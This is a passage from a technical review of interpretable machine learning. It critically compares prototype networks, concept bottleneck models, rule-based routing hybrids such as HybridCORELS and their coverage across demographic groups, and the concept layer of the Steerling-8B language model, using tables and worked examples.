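If the blank image lies at a squared distance of 3 from the prototype and the photograph at 0.5, the values add up to −2.5. Pixels with negative values brought the photograph closer to the prototype. ProtoPFaith also removes the logarithm, so the final layer is a weighted sum of the distances. It therefore explains a modified ProtoPNet rather than the original.

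Exact Shapley values take too much computation, so ProtoPFaith uses an existing approximation, DASP. Instead of running the network on every subset of pixels, DASP treats the random choice of missing pixels as noise and passes its mean and variance through the network. This still takes about 90 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. Wolf and colleagues write that their explanations comply with all the axioms, but the proof covers exact Shapley values, not this approximation.

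Their perturbation test uses the training image from which each prototype came, whose distance to the prototype is zero. They blanked out its pixels in the order in which a map ranked them and measured how fast the distance grew. Larger scores are better (the paper reports them with a minus sign):

| Data set | ProtoPNet's maps | ProtoPFaith |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.0004 | 3.72 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.0018 | 1.85 |
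| Chest X-rays | 0.0014 | 8.82 |

ProtoPFaith scored more than 1,000 times higher in every case, but the test favours it because Shapley values, like the test, measure the effect of removing pixels. ProtoPFaith's top pixels may also be scattered over the image, while ProtoPNet's form a compact patch, and removing scattered pixels may disturb an encoder more. These effects probably do not explain such a large difference, and blanking the pixels that ProtoPNet's maps rank highest hardly changed the distance.

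ProtoPFaith's maps are harder to read because they spread over much of the image, often including large parts of the background. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the prototypes encode most of the image. If so, "this head looks like that head" often misdescribes a match, and no crop of the training photograph can show what the prototype represents.

### PixPNet

Carmichael and colleagues' PixPNet restricts which pixels each cell can depend on, so its maps need no estimate of where the evidence lies. It takes its patch vectors from an earlier encoder layer, where receptive fields are smaller, and an algorithm calculates exactly which pixels can affect each cell. In the map for a prototype, each pixel gets the highest similarity among the cells that depend on it. Pixels outside a cell's receptive field cannot have influenced that cell, but the map does not show which pixels inside it mattered.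 PixPNet also replaces the final layer with a plain sum of the ten similarities for each species. By the researchers' count, this reduces the explanation of a prediction from 4,000 numbers to 10.

The table shows results on uncropped CUB photographs. The last two columns give the share of pixels needed to recover the prototype's original similarity, measured with the same restoration test that Gautam and colleagues used. A lower share is better.

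| Encoder | Average receptive field (% of image) | Accuracy (%) | Pixels needed, PixPNet's map (%) | Pixels needed, enlarged grid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, earlier layer | 9.7 | 75.3 | 13.0 | 84.1 |
| VGG-16, earlier layer | 15.7 | 76.4 | 7.0 | 35.5 |
| VGG-16, later layer | 52.5 | 79.8 | 32.0 | 55.5 |
| VGG-19, later layer | 70.4 | 80.1 | 43.4 | 92.9 |
| ResNeXt | 100 | 81.8 | – | – |

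Carmichael and colleagues state that PixPNet improves interpretability without sacrificing accuracy. This holds for the versions with large receptive fields, but the version whose cells depend on a tenth of the image is 6.4 points less accurate than the one whose cells depend on all of it. They also count the ResNeXt version among the networks that truly localise object parts, which contradicts their criticism of ProtoPNet. Comparisons with older networks are also difficult because, as Carmichael and colleagues found, the published code for ProtoPNet and its successors used test-set accuracy to guide training, which can inflate the reported results.

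They also tested PRP on two encoders. On a ResNet-18, PRP needed 25.4 per cent of the pixels, compared with 96.8 per cent for the enlarged grid and 4.1 per cent for PixPNet's map. But on a ResNet-50, PRP needed all the pixels, slightly worse than the enlarged grid's 97.8 per cent. The advantage that Gautam and colleagues found with a ResNet-34 therefore does not extend to every encoder.

Small receptive fields do not ensure that a network uses the right part. The BagNet in the first audit also had small receptive fields, but it often used the head to predict concepts about wings.

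### Showing examples of each concept

An attribution map explains one score for one image. To learn what a concept represents in a model more generally, a user can look at examples. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot et al., 2026) proposes a design in which every concept prediction depends on stored pictures, called prototypes. The model segments the image into parts, and an encoder finds the most similar prototype for each part. The model then assigns that prototype's concepts, such as "small, cyan, sphere, metal", to the part.

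A table lists each prototype's picture and concepts. If only two of the pictures have the concept "red", the model predicts "red" exactly when part of the image matches one of those two. Halfway through training, the method replaces each prototype with the closest part of a training image, so that the pictures are realistic. The model also computes each prototype's vector from its picture, so the vector cannot contain information that the picture lacks.

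On CUB, the design was about as accurate as a standard concept bottleneck model (63.4 against 63.6 per cent), and an ordinary network reached 64.5 per cent. On celebrity faces, the design lost 1 point on the task and almost 3 points on the concepts.

Users can also correct the table. Colamonaco and colleagues trained the model on coloured digits with some wrong concept labels, so some prototypes had the wrong digit. Relabelling those prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.8 to 97.8 per cent, and deleting them raised it from 92.9 to 96.9. Each edit affects all later predictions. Mislabelled digits are easy to spot, but mistakes about the shape of a bird's bill would be harder to find.

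The encoder that matches parts with prototypes is still opaque, so the table shows which pictures count as "red" but not why a new part matched one of them. On CUB, the model treats the whole photograph as a single part, so each row of the table pairs an entire bird with its list of concepts, and a user cannot tell whether the match depended on the wings or the head. The audits raised the same question of grounding, and an attribution map of the match could help answer it.

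*PiPS*, by Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues (2026), adds example pictures to a trained network that labels every pixel of an image. The method rotates the values that enter the final layer so that each one responds to a compact region, then rotates the layer's weights to match, which leaves the output unchanged. The network therefore still scores 85.7 per cent for overlap with the true regions, while two networks with built-in prototypes scored almost 6 points below their own baseline. But PiPS locates each example by projecting the most active cell onto the image, so it makes the same assumption about position as ProtoPNet's heat maps.

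### Three attribution methods on the same concept scores

To test whether concept scores depend on the right region, Alshami and colleagues used the energy pointing game in CBM-Bench. For each concept, it measures the share of the positive attribution that falls inside the annotated region M:

$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} \max(A_i, 0)}{\sum_{i} \max(A_i, 0)}$$

They applied Grad-CAM and two other methods to each concept score. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM's coarse map by a finer gradient-based map, and Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. The results for the standard concept bottleneck model are below. The last column gives the average share of the image that the annotated parts cover, calculated from the part sizes that Alshami and colleagues list. A map that spread its attribution evenly over the image would get about this score.

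| Data set | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input×Gradient | Even map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.22 | – |
| PartImageNet | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On CUB, the same model looks poorly grounded with two methods and fairly well grounded with Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Grad-CAM may score higher partly because fine gradient maps tend to pick out edges, and a bird usually has sharper edges than its background. The CUB regions also appear to be outlines of whole birds, since those are the only masks whose sizes the paper lists for this data set. If so, even a score of 0.65 means that about a third of the attribution falls outside the bird, and the score does not show whether a wing concept depends on the wing. On Pascal-Part, where the regions are single parts, all three methods did little better than an even map.

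The methods also rank the models differently by how well grounded they are. Across the six models on CUB, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM was 0.54, and the correlation of each with Input×Gradient was −0.03. The minimal bottleneck model came last under Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM but tied for first under Input×Gradient. The correlations were higher on PartImageNet, at 0.54 to 0.77, but six models are too few to estimate correlations precisely.

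A low score in the energy pointing game can mean either that the concept depends on the wrong region or that the attribution map is wrong about what the concept depends on. The game cannot distinguish between these. Saralajew and colleagues avoided this problem by blurring the named part and measuring the change in the concept score, which requires no attribution map.

### Whether the combination is more coherent

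For a network with a linear final layer, there is a mathematical limit to what the combination can improve. Wolf and colleagues point out that, by the linearity axiom, the weighted sum of the prototypes' maps is the map for the class:

$$A_i(\hat{y}) = \sum_k w_k\,A_i(s_k)$$

In the earlier sparrow example, the clay-coloured sparrow's class score weighted similarity to the clay-coloured head by 1.2 and similarity to the Brewer's head by −0.1. If a pixel adds 0.5 to the first similarity and 1.0 to the second, it contributes 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.5 to the class score. Applying the same attribution method to the whole network also gives 0.5. Attributing each similarity separately is useful because it shows that the pixel also supported the match with the rival species, but it doesn't make the total more faithful.

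The same equation applies to disagreement between methods. If two linear methods, such as Shapley values and Input×Gradient, gave the same attributions for every prototype's score, they would also give the same attributions for the class score, so any disagreement about the class score must come from at least one prototype. Splitting the explanation by prototype can show where the methods disagree, but it cannot remove the disagreement, and it may reveal differences that had cancelled out in the total.

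This argument concerns two explanations of the same network. A prototype or concept model could still have more coherent explanations than an ordinary network, because its training shapes the encoder differently. None of the experiments above tests this, although three come close.

Gautam and colleagues compared PRP with whole-network maps for finding the training images that contained the yellow square. The table includes two clustering methods, one designed for a single map per image and the other for several.

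| Training images with the square | Whole-network maps, single-map method (%) | PRP maps, single-map method (%) | PRP maps, multi-map method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the stop signs | 64.7 | 53.6 | 99.6 |
| A fifth of the stop signs | 72.9 | 76.3 | 94.5 |
| 15 per cent, mislabelled as speed limits | 97.6 | 80.2 | 99.4 |

Having a separate map for each prototype had the practical benefit of making the multi-map method possible. However, with the same clustering method, the PRP maps did worse than the whole-network maps on two of the three data sets. The comparison also measures how well the maps reveal an artefact, not how coherent they are.

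Carmichael and colleagues measured coherence more directly, by counting the prototypes that fell on the same body part in at least 80 per cent of photographs. With the later layer of VGG-16, 69.5 per cent of prototypes met this threshold on PixPNet's maps and 44.1 per cent on the enlarged grid. With a ResNet-50, the enlarged grid scored higher, at 53.5 per cent against 47.9 per cent for PixPNet's maps. Both kinds of map explain the same prototypes, so the comparison does not cover explanations of the whole network.

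Alshami and colleagues measured how similar the regions highlighted for the same concept were across photographs. The six concept models scored between 46 and 52 per cent on CUB, but we cannot tell whether this is high without a score for an ordinary network. A direct test would apply the same attribution methods to the class scores of an ordinary network and to the concept or prototype scores of a hybrid with the same encoder. It would then compare how much the maps vary between similar images and between methods.

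## Hybrids that send some inputs to rules and the rest to an opaque model

In prototype and concept models, every prediction passes through an opaque encoder. In a routing hybrid, a transparent component, usually a short list of rules, decides some inputs without one. Most of this research uses tabular data with readable columns, such as criminal records or census data.

Ferry and Laberge trained one such hybrid on the COMPAS data to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. It has three rules:

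1. If the person has no prior offences and is at least 30, predict no reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the person has more than five prior offences and is aged 24 to 30, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the person has one to three prior offences and is at least 30, predict no reoffending.

A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is opaque as a whole, makes the predictions for everyone else. The rules cover 42.7 per cent of the test cases, and the hybrid predicts 68.1 per cent of all cases correctly.

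### The price of coverage

The accuracy of a routing hybrid is the average of its two parts, weighted by coverage. If the rules decide 60 per cent of inputs with 92 per cent accuracy and the opaque model decides the other 40 per cent with 85 per cent accuracy, the overall accuracy is

$$0.60 \times 92 + 0.40 \times 85 = 55.2 + 34.0 = 89.2 \text{ per cent}$$

The rules aren't necessarily the better model, because they may have been given the easier inputs. Their effect on overall accuracy depends on how many of those inputs the opaque model would have classified correctly. If it would have classified 93 per cent of them correctly, its overall accuracy on its own would have been 89.8 per cent, so using the rules lowers accuracy by 0.6 percentage points.

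Training looks for the rules r that minimise

$$\text{error} + \lambda\,|r| + \beta\,(1-\text{coverage})$$

where |r| is the number of rules. Suppose the hybrid above has three rules, with λ = 0.001 and β = 0.05. Its total is 0.108 + 0.003 + 0.020 = 0.131. A fourth rule would cover another 10 per cent of inputs but add 0.2 points of error. The new total would be 0.110 + 0.004 + 0.015 = 0.129, so the rule is worth adding. With β = 0.01, the totals would be 0.115 and 0.117, and it would not be.

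### Wang's hybrid rule sets

*Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019) builds a hybrid around a trained opaque model and needs access only to that model's predictions. The hybrid checks each input against a set of positive rules, then a set of negative ones, and sends any input that satisfies neither to the opaque model. Training adds and removes rules partly at random and keeps most of the changes that improve the objective.

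The table shows the highest coverage, in per cent, that Wang reached without losing accuracy. AdaBoost and XGBoost also combine many trees, and an LSTM is a neural network for sequences such as text.

| Opaque model | Juvenile delinquency | Credit-card default | Reoffending | Hospital readmission | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82 | 91 | 82 | 10 | – |
| AdaBoost | 61 | 89 | 79 | 26 | – |
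| XGBoost | 78 | 90 | 65 | 20 | – |
| LSTM | – | – | – | – | 43 |

No hybrid in the table needed more than five rules. Wang apparently used test accuracy to choose the maximum for each cell, so the coverage possible without losing accuracy would probably be somewhat lower on new data.

The rules can also cover most cases but predict only one outcome. The hybrid with XGBoost for juvenile delinquency has a single rule, which predicts no delinquency for young people who did not report certain kinds of violence and theft around them. The rule covers 78 per cent of cases, but XGBoost makes every prediction that someone will become delinquent. The hybrid therefore gives exact reasons only for favourable predictions, though people with unfavourable ones may need reasons most. In one of the census models in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, two rules cover 71.6 per cent of people and predict only incomes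 below $50,000.

Wang also applied the method to 51,228 medical crowdfunding appeals to predict which would raise less than a tenth of their target. A neural network that used a week of daily data reached 96 per cent accuracy. A hybrid whose seven rules covered 82 per cent of appeals reached only 77 per cent. However, the rules use only information available at launch, so a patient can get a warning a week earlier.

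One of the rules predicts failure for every appeal launched in June. The data end in June 2018, so the latest appeals may have had little time to raise money. A reader can spot and question such a rule much more easily than the same pattern inside the network.

*Hybrid Predictive Model* adds a version that replaces the rules with a weighted sum and two thresholds. It predicts "yes" above the upper threshold and "no" below the lower one, and the opaque model decides the cases in between. On the juvenile data, the weighted sum decided 85.5 per cent of cases, compared with 80.0 per cent for a rule set with the same accuracy (90.6 per cent). The weighted sums generally used more features than the rule sets had conditions, so they take longer to read.

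### HybridCORELS and its certificate

Wang's random search makes coverage hard to control. When Ferry and Laberge reran it with identical settings, coverage varied widely between runs. Danqing Pan, Tong Wang and Satoshi Hara later designed the companion rule list, which produces several hybrids at once because the opaque model can take over after any rule in the list. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that training a companion rule list maximises the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage. The training also relies on local search. On COMPAS, a user who wanted at least 50 per cent coverage would have had to accept about 75 per cent in half of the runs.

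HybridCORELS, Ferry and Laberge's own method, lets the user set a minimum coverage and keeps β so small that its term only breaks ties. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) gives a general reason to prefer such a hard limit, which is that a penalty on uncovered inputs can miss some of the best compromises between error and coverage, whatever its weight.

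The method extends CORELS, an algorithm for rule lists that Rudin co-developed. It builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest objective any extension of a list could reach. Suppose two rules make 90 errors on 1,000 training cases, and 20 errors among the remaining cases are unavoidable because people with identical records had different outcomes. With λ = 0.01, every longer list that starts with these two rules scores at least 0.110 + 0.030 = 0.140. If the search has already found a list scoring 0.130, it can discard all these longer lists without examining them.

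When the search has examined or discarded every possible list, it has proved that no better one exists. This proof, called the certificate of optimality, applies only to the training data and a fixed collection of at most 300 candidate rules, each with one or two conditions. It does not cover the opaque model, and a search that reaches the one-hour limit before finishing provides no certificate.

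HybridCORELS has two versions, which differ in whether the opaque model or the rules are trained first. If the opaque model is trained first, the search can choose rules that correct the model's mistakes. This version also suits an organisation that already uses an opaque model. If the rules are trained first, they take the cases they can decide well, and the opaque model then specialises in the rest. The opaque model still trains on all the data, because training only on the cases the rules don't cover could cause overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. Each uncovered case counts e^α times as much as a covered one, or 2.72 times for α = 1. In tests with AdaBoost, moderate weighting usually helped, raising the opaque part's accuracy by up to 2.27 points.

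Ferry and Laberge compared the methods on COMPAS and two sets of census data. On both census sets, HybridCORELS covered about 70 per cent of cases with the same accuracy as the opaque model alone. For one split of the employment data, they printed each method's most accurate hybrid with coverage between 60 and 80 per cent:

| Method | Rules | Accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid rule set | 2 | 72.8 | 64.3 |
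| Companion rule list | 5 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| HybridCORELS, opaque model first | 4 | 73.7 | 73.0 |
| HybridCORELS, opaque model last | 6 | 74.0 | 70.1 |

The companion rule list, which has no certificate, does about as well here as the two optimal methods, so the main practical benefit of HybridCORELS is control over coverage.

### Whether there is a best level of coverage

On COMPAS, hybrids with the opaque model trained last were most accurate at an intermediate coverage, where they beat the opaque model alone. The three-rule hybrid above is one of them. Ferry and Laberge connect this result to a theorem. Let M be the number of training cases, C the coverage, and |H_s| and |H_c| the numbers of possible simple and complex models. If some hybrid makes no errors at all and the region for the rules is known, the probability that the trained hybrid's true error exceeds ε is at most

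$$(1-|H_c|)\,C^M + (1-|H_s|)(1-C)^M + |H_c|\bigl((1-C)e^{-\varepsilon}+C\bigr)^M + |H_s|\bigl(Ce^{-\varepsilon}+1-C\bigr)^M$$

As coverage grows, the third term rises because fewer cases remain to test the opaque model, and the fourth term falls because more cases test the rules. For example, with a million complex models, 100 simple ones, 300 training cases and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.31 at 20 per cent coverage, 0.009 at 35 per cent and 0.44 at 50 per cent. The best coverage falls as the opaque model becomes more complex and rises with more data.

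However, the theorem doesn't show that a hybrid should beat an opaque model. At zero coverage the formula gives 1 + |H_c|e^(−εM), which is above 1 and therefore uninformative. It exceeds 1 only because the proof allows for rules that no training case has tested. The standard bound for an opaque model alone, if it can fit the data perfectly, is |H_c|e^(−εM), which in the example is about 0.0000001, far below the hybrid's best value. Ferry and Laberge warn that their bound is loose and that practitioners have to find the best coverage by experiment. The evidence for a gain in accuracy is therefore the COMPAS result, which did not clearly recur on the census data.

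### Trees that can defer

A decision tree can also route inputs if some of its leaves defer, passing inputs to the opaque model instead of predicting. Schwartz and colleagues compare errors on the training cases that reach each leaf. The leaf defers if the opaque model's errors plus a penalty for each deferred case total less than the majority label's errors. Suppose 100 training cases reach a leaf, and the majority label is wrong for 12 of them while the opaque model is wrong for 6. With a penalty of 0.05 per case, the total for deferring is 6 + 5 = 11, which is less than 12, so the leaf defers.

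They compared three ways to build such trees on 15 data sets. The simplest is to grow an ordinary tree and then choose which leaves should defer. Its average error was within 0.6 points of the other two, which account for deferral from the start. The other two did better on artificial data in which the opaque model was much more accurate in some regions than in others.

Schwartz and colleagues also put a tree on top of yes-or-no concept scores for CUB. With at most eight questions per photograph, it matched a concept bottleneck model whose final network had 60,000 parameters. The tree classified 57 per cent of the photographs, and an opaque model classified the rest directly from the image. When the tree classifies a photograph, a reader can follow every step from concepts to species. But the audits of CUB found that even yes-or-no scores can encode the species, and a reader cannot detect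 this from the tree.

In *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) warn that a hybrid will tend to defer inputs where the opaque model looks best on the training data, which may be exactly where that model has overfitted. In some of their tests, the opaque model's error on deferred cases was more than ten times the simple model's error on the others, though part of that gap must reflect harder cases. As a remedy, they also train the opaque model on cases outside the deferred region, with more weight on the nearest ones, which resembles Ferry and Laberge's weighting. They then train a second small tree on the cases the first one deferred, and repeat the process so that each stage leaves fewer inputs for the opaque model.

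### Route, Interpret, Repeat

Rules on pixels would be useless, so a version for images has to route by concepts. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, call their method Route, Interpret, Repeat. It starts from a trained network, keeps its encoder fixed and predicts concepts from the encoder's output. Each round then has three steps:

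1. A selector, which is a small neural network, reads the concept scores and picks the images that the new expert will handle.
2. The expert learns to reproduce the current opaque model's predictions for those images from the concepts. It is also a small network, but software can extract a logical formula from it, such as "grey legs and a solid belly pattern".
3. A new opaque model learns what the expert left unexplained, with the emphasis on images that no expert covers. The next round starts from this remainder.

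The rounds stop when the experts cover at least 90 per cent of images or the remainder's accuracy falls below 70 per cent. This took three to six experts. Experts can give different reasons for the same species; for the bay-breasted warbler, one relied on leg colour and others on the pattern of the belly or back.

The first four rows below give accuracy, and the three medical rows give AUC. The last column shows results for PCBM-h, the concept model with an opaque correction.

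| Data set and encoder | Original network | Experts, on the images they cover | Coverage (%) | Experts and remainder | PCBM-h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet | 0.88 | 0.86 | 90 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| CUB, vision transformer | 0.92 | 0.91 | 95 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| AwA2, ResNet | 0.89 | 0.87 | 91 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| AwA2, vision transformer | 0.99 | 0.97 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
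| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 94 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays (fluid around the lungs) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 98 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Ghosh and colleagues state that the method does not hurt the original network's performance, but they base this on the experts alone, which handle the easier images. The complete system scores 0.02 to 0.05 lower than the original. On CUB with the ResNet, the figures imply that the remainder classifies only about two thirds of its images correctly. The original network also did badly on the images left over, so the routing did not cause most of those errors. PCBM-h does slightly better than the complete system in six of the seven rows, but its opaque correction affects every prediction.

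The formulas also helped the researchers find a shortcut. A network that separated waterbirds from landbirds classified 96 per cent of waterbirds correctly on water but 67 per cent on land. The formula for a waterbird that it had mistaken for a landbird contained the concept "forest". After the researchers removed background information from the encoder and trained new experts, accuracy was 89 to 91 per cent on both backgrounds.

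Coverage of 90 per cent provides less transparency here than in a rule list, because the selector and the encoder that produces the concept scores are both opaque. A user cannot see why an image went to one expert rather than another, whereas in a rule list the condition that routes an input is also the reason for its prediction. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) acknowledges that its own selector has the same limitation.

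### Unequal access to readable decisions

In the three-rule COMPAS hybrid, the rules cannot decide the case of anyone under 24. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) measure such differences between groups in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*. Their Interpretability Coverage Disparity (ICD) is the share of cases decided by rules in the best-covered group minus the share in the worst-covered group. If the rules decide 80 per cent of cases in one group and 50 per cent in another, the ICD is 0.30. The ICD does not depend on whether the predictions are right.

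They tested hybrid rule sets, companion rule lists and both versions of HybridCORELS on COMPAS and two census data sets, with groups defined by age, gender or race. For each method they trained 10,010 models on resampled data and kept those with nearly the best accuracy for their level of coverage. Coverage differed substantially between groups in almost every setting. Some gaps came close to 1, meaning the rules decided nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. With hybrid rule sets on COMPAS, African-American defendants generally had lower coverage than the other racial groups.

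The gaps were usually largest when overall coverage was between 25 and 75 per cent. Jabbar Zare and colleagues attribute this to both components being active, but the pattern is partly arithmetic. With two groups of equal size, the ICD can be at most 0.2 when overall coverage is 10 per cent, whereas it can reach 1 at 50 per cent.

Equally accurate models also differed in whose cases they decided by rule. For each person, the researchers calculated the share of models in which a rule decides the case. A share near one half means that the person is about equally likely to get a readable or an opaque decision, depending on which model is chosen. Such cases were also most common at intermediate coverage.

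As a remedy, they add a maximum ICD to HybridCORELS. Whenever the search finds a better rule list, it rejects the list if the gap between groups exceeds this limit. With a limit of 0.05 on the training data, the gaps on COMPAS test data became much smaller, while accuracy hardly changed and the lists grew only slightly. The predictions often became more equal across groups too. Among models with the highest coverage, tightening the limit from 0.25 to 0.05 reduced the largest difference in true positive rate between groups from about 0.25 to 0.18. The limit did not make the treatment of individuals less arbitrary.

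Equal coverage does not guarantee equally useful explanations. Even with the same coverage, one group might mostly get rules that predict a favourable outcome while another mostly gets rules that predict an unfavourable one. Jabbar Zare and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether more coverage helps disadvantaged groups understand the decisions made about them.

### Explaining the inputs that no rule covers

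The hybrid sends an input to the opaque model when it meets none of the rules' conditions. This explains exactly why the input was sent there, but not why the model made its prediction. Wang therefore describes the hybrid as a first step before a post-hoc explainer, which has its usual limits when applied to the remaining inputs. If the rules cover 70 per cent of inputs, only 30 per cent of predictions need a post-hoc explanation, but these tend to be the cases that simple rules could not decide well.

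Similar inputs can get different kinds of explanation when they fall on opposite sides of the boundary between the rules and the opaque model. In the COMPAS hybrid, a 30-year-old with no prior offences gets the first rule as an exact explanation. A 29-year-old with the same record goes to the random forest and gets, at best, a list of estimated feature contributions. The two explanations cannot be compared directly.

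The boundary also affects post-hoc explanations. If a user runs LIME on the whole hybrid, some of the altered copies it makes of the 29-year-old's record will have an age of 30 or more. The first rule will decide those copies, so the explanation will mix the rule with the forest. Running LIME on the forest alone avoids this, and the user can read the rules separately.

Heile and colleagues avoid post-hoc methods in some cases by making the last model in the sequence a single small tree or an additive model. Where accuracy requires an ensemble of trees, the ensemble only has to handle a small region of the data, where many of its branches can never apply. The researchers can therefore replace it with a simpler model that gives the same predictions in that region.

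## Steerling-8B: a language model with a concept layer

A bird classifier can work with 112 concepts because it has only one task. A language model needs far more because it has to continue a text on any subject, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Early concept layers for text kept to narrow tasks. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the CB-LLM, which adds a layer of named concepts and a linear prediction layer to an existing language model. One version classifies text and another generates it. ChatGPT supplied concepts for news categories such as sport and business. Gao and colleagues classify CB-LLM as a side-by-side hybrid whose adversarial training removes information about the concepts from its side channel. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that many such methods depend on a fixed list of concepts or on a single concept stage near the output.

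Steerling-8B also has a single concept stage near the output, but its list contains more than 33,000 concepts. The company Guide Labs trained the model from scratch on 1.35 trillion tokens and released it in February 2026. The announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first inherently interpretable language model. The technical report, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), followed in June and contains most of the evidence for that claim.

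### From documents to 33,732 concepts

The company built its concept library, Atlas, in three steps:

1. An existing language model, Mistral Small, read 44 million short passages from 6.6 million documents and gave each passage about 10 to 15 free-form tags. This produced 14 million different tags.
2. Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters. Mistral rated the coherence of each cluster, which eliminated about 17,000 of them, and named the rest. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. Labels for tone, demographic groups and alignment brought the total to 33,732.
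3. A smaller network, the annotator, learned from these examples to label any passage. It then labelled the 11 billion passages of the training text.

In one of the report's examples, the passage "Alice likes ice cream" has the labels "female" and "dessert".

The annotator's labels are noisier than the library itself. Mistral rated each concept's relevance to its passage from 1 to 5. Concepts from the original tags averaged 3.50, while the annotator's labels on new passages averaged 2.94. Guide Labs counts a rating of 2 as a success, although a 2 means a minimal connection or a surface-level mention. Many of the annotator's labels therefore probably name something that the passage only mentions briefly.

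Mistral had tagged the passages, named the clusters and judged the results, so the library also needed a check by people. For each concept, the researchers listed the words that are much more common in passages with that concept than elsewhere. Nine people saw the word lists for 100 concepts, without the names, and wrote their own. In 55 per cent of 303 responses they found a recognisable concept, and in 17 per cent they found the words incoherent. Eight people then rated how well several names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from:

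| Name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas's name | 3.98 |
| Name written by a person | 3.50 |
| Name of a concept with a similar meaning | 2.72 |
| Name of a neighbouring concept in the library's subject tree | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that Mistral's names are not arbitrary, although 34 concepts are only a thousandth of the library. The study compared names with text, so it cannot show whether a concept's name matches how Steerling uses it.

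### Splitting the state into three parts

The main part of Steerling is a 32-layer transformer, the standard deep network for language. For each position in the text, it produces a state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary language model, the output layer multiplies h by a list of weights W_y for each possible token y to get the token's logit, a score that the model converts into a probability. Steerling works the same way, but it is a diffusion model that fills in hidden tokens in blocks of 64, in any order within a block, instead of writing strictly from left to right.

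The concept layer sits between the transformer and the output layer. Two small networks read h. One computes a score between 0 and 1 for each of the 33,732 known concepts, and the other does the same for 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels and take their meaning from training. Each concept also has a learned vector as long as h. The layer multiplies the vectors by their scores and adds them up:

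$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

Here k_i and K_i are the score and vector of a known concept, and u_j and U_j are those of a discovered one. The residual ε is whatever the concepts leave over. To keep explanations short, the finished model uses only the 32 highest known scores and the 128 highest discovered scores at each position. Because the output layer is linear, the logit is a sum of separate contributions:

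$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y) + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Suppose the model is completing "My landlord won't return my" and the candidates are "deposit" and "keys". To keep the arithmetic short, let each state have two numbers instead of 4,096. With invented values, h is (2.0, 0.9), the weights for "deposit" are (2, 1) and those for "keys" are (1, 2):

| Part | Score | Vector | Score × vector | Adds to "deposit" | Adds to "keys" |
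|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord law (known) | 0.9 | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.90, 0.45) | 2.25 | 1.80 |
| Banking (known) | 0.4 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.20, 0.20) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| An unnamed discovered concept | 0.8 | (1.0, −0.5) | (0.80, −0.40) | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Residual | | | (0.10, 0.65) | 0.85 | 1.40 |
| Total | | | (2.00, 0.90) | 4.90 | 3.80 |

Every number in the last two columns is exact, and "deposit" has the higher logit. Landlord law makes the largest contribution to "deposit", but it raises "keys" almost as much, and only differences between logits affect the probabilities. The discovered concept gives "deposit" an advantage of 1.20, while landlord law gives it 0.45. Without the discovered concept, and with the residual unchanged, "keys" would have the higher logit, at 3.80 to 3.70. Guide Labs ranks concepts by their contribution to the chosen token, so a concept can rank first even if it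 did little to decide the choice.

The report shows Steerling's answer to the question of whether to put all one's savings into one stock. For one part of the answer, the leading concepts were "Risk and Danger" (0.017), "Investing and Capital Markets" (0.011) and "Retail Speculative Trading" (0.0094). The next two were "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address", which fits a numbered list of advice to "you". The report does not give the scale of these values. If they are shares of the total, the top five concepts account for about 5 per cent of it.

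### Four losses and a schedule

The sum would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless, so their meaning has to come from training. Steerling's training minimises four losses together.

The first is the usual error in predicting hidden tokens. The second compares the known concept scores with the annotator's labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so training first combines the scores k_{c,t} of concept c at every token t into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

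$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_{t}\,(1-k_{c,t})$$

With scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on three tokens, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.78. One high score anywhere in the passage is enough to make the result high, so the loss would be just as low if "dessert" were active on the full stop instead of on "ice cream". This makes the concept scores of single tokens less reliable than those of passages.

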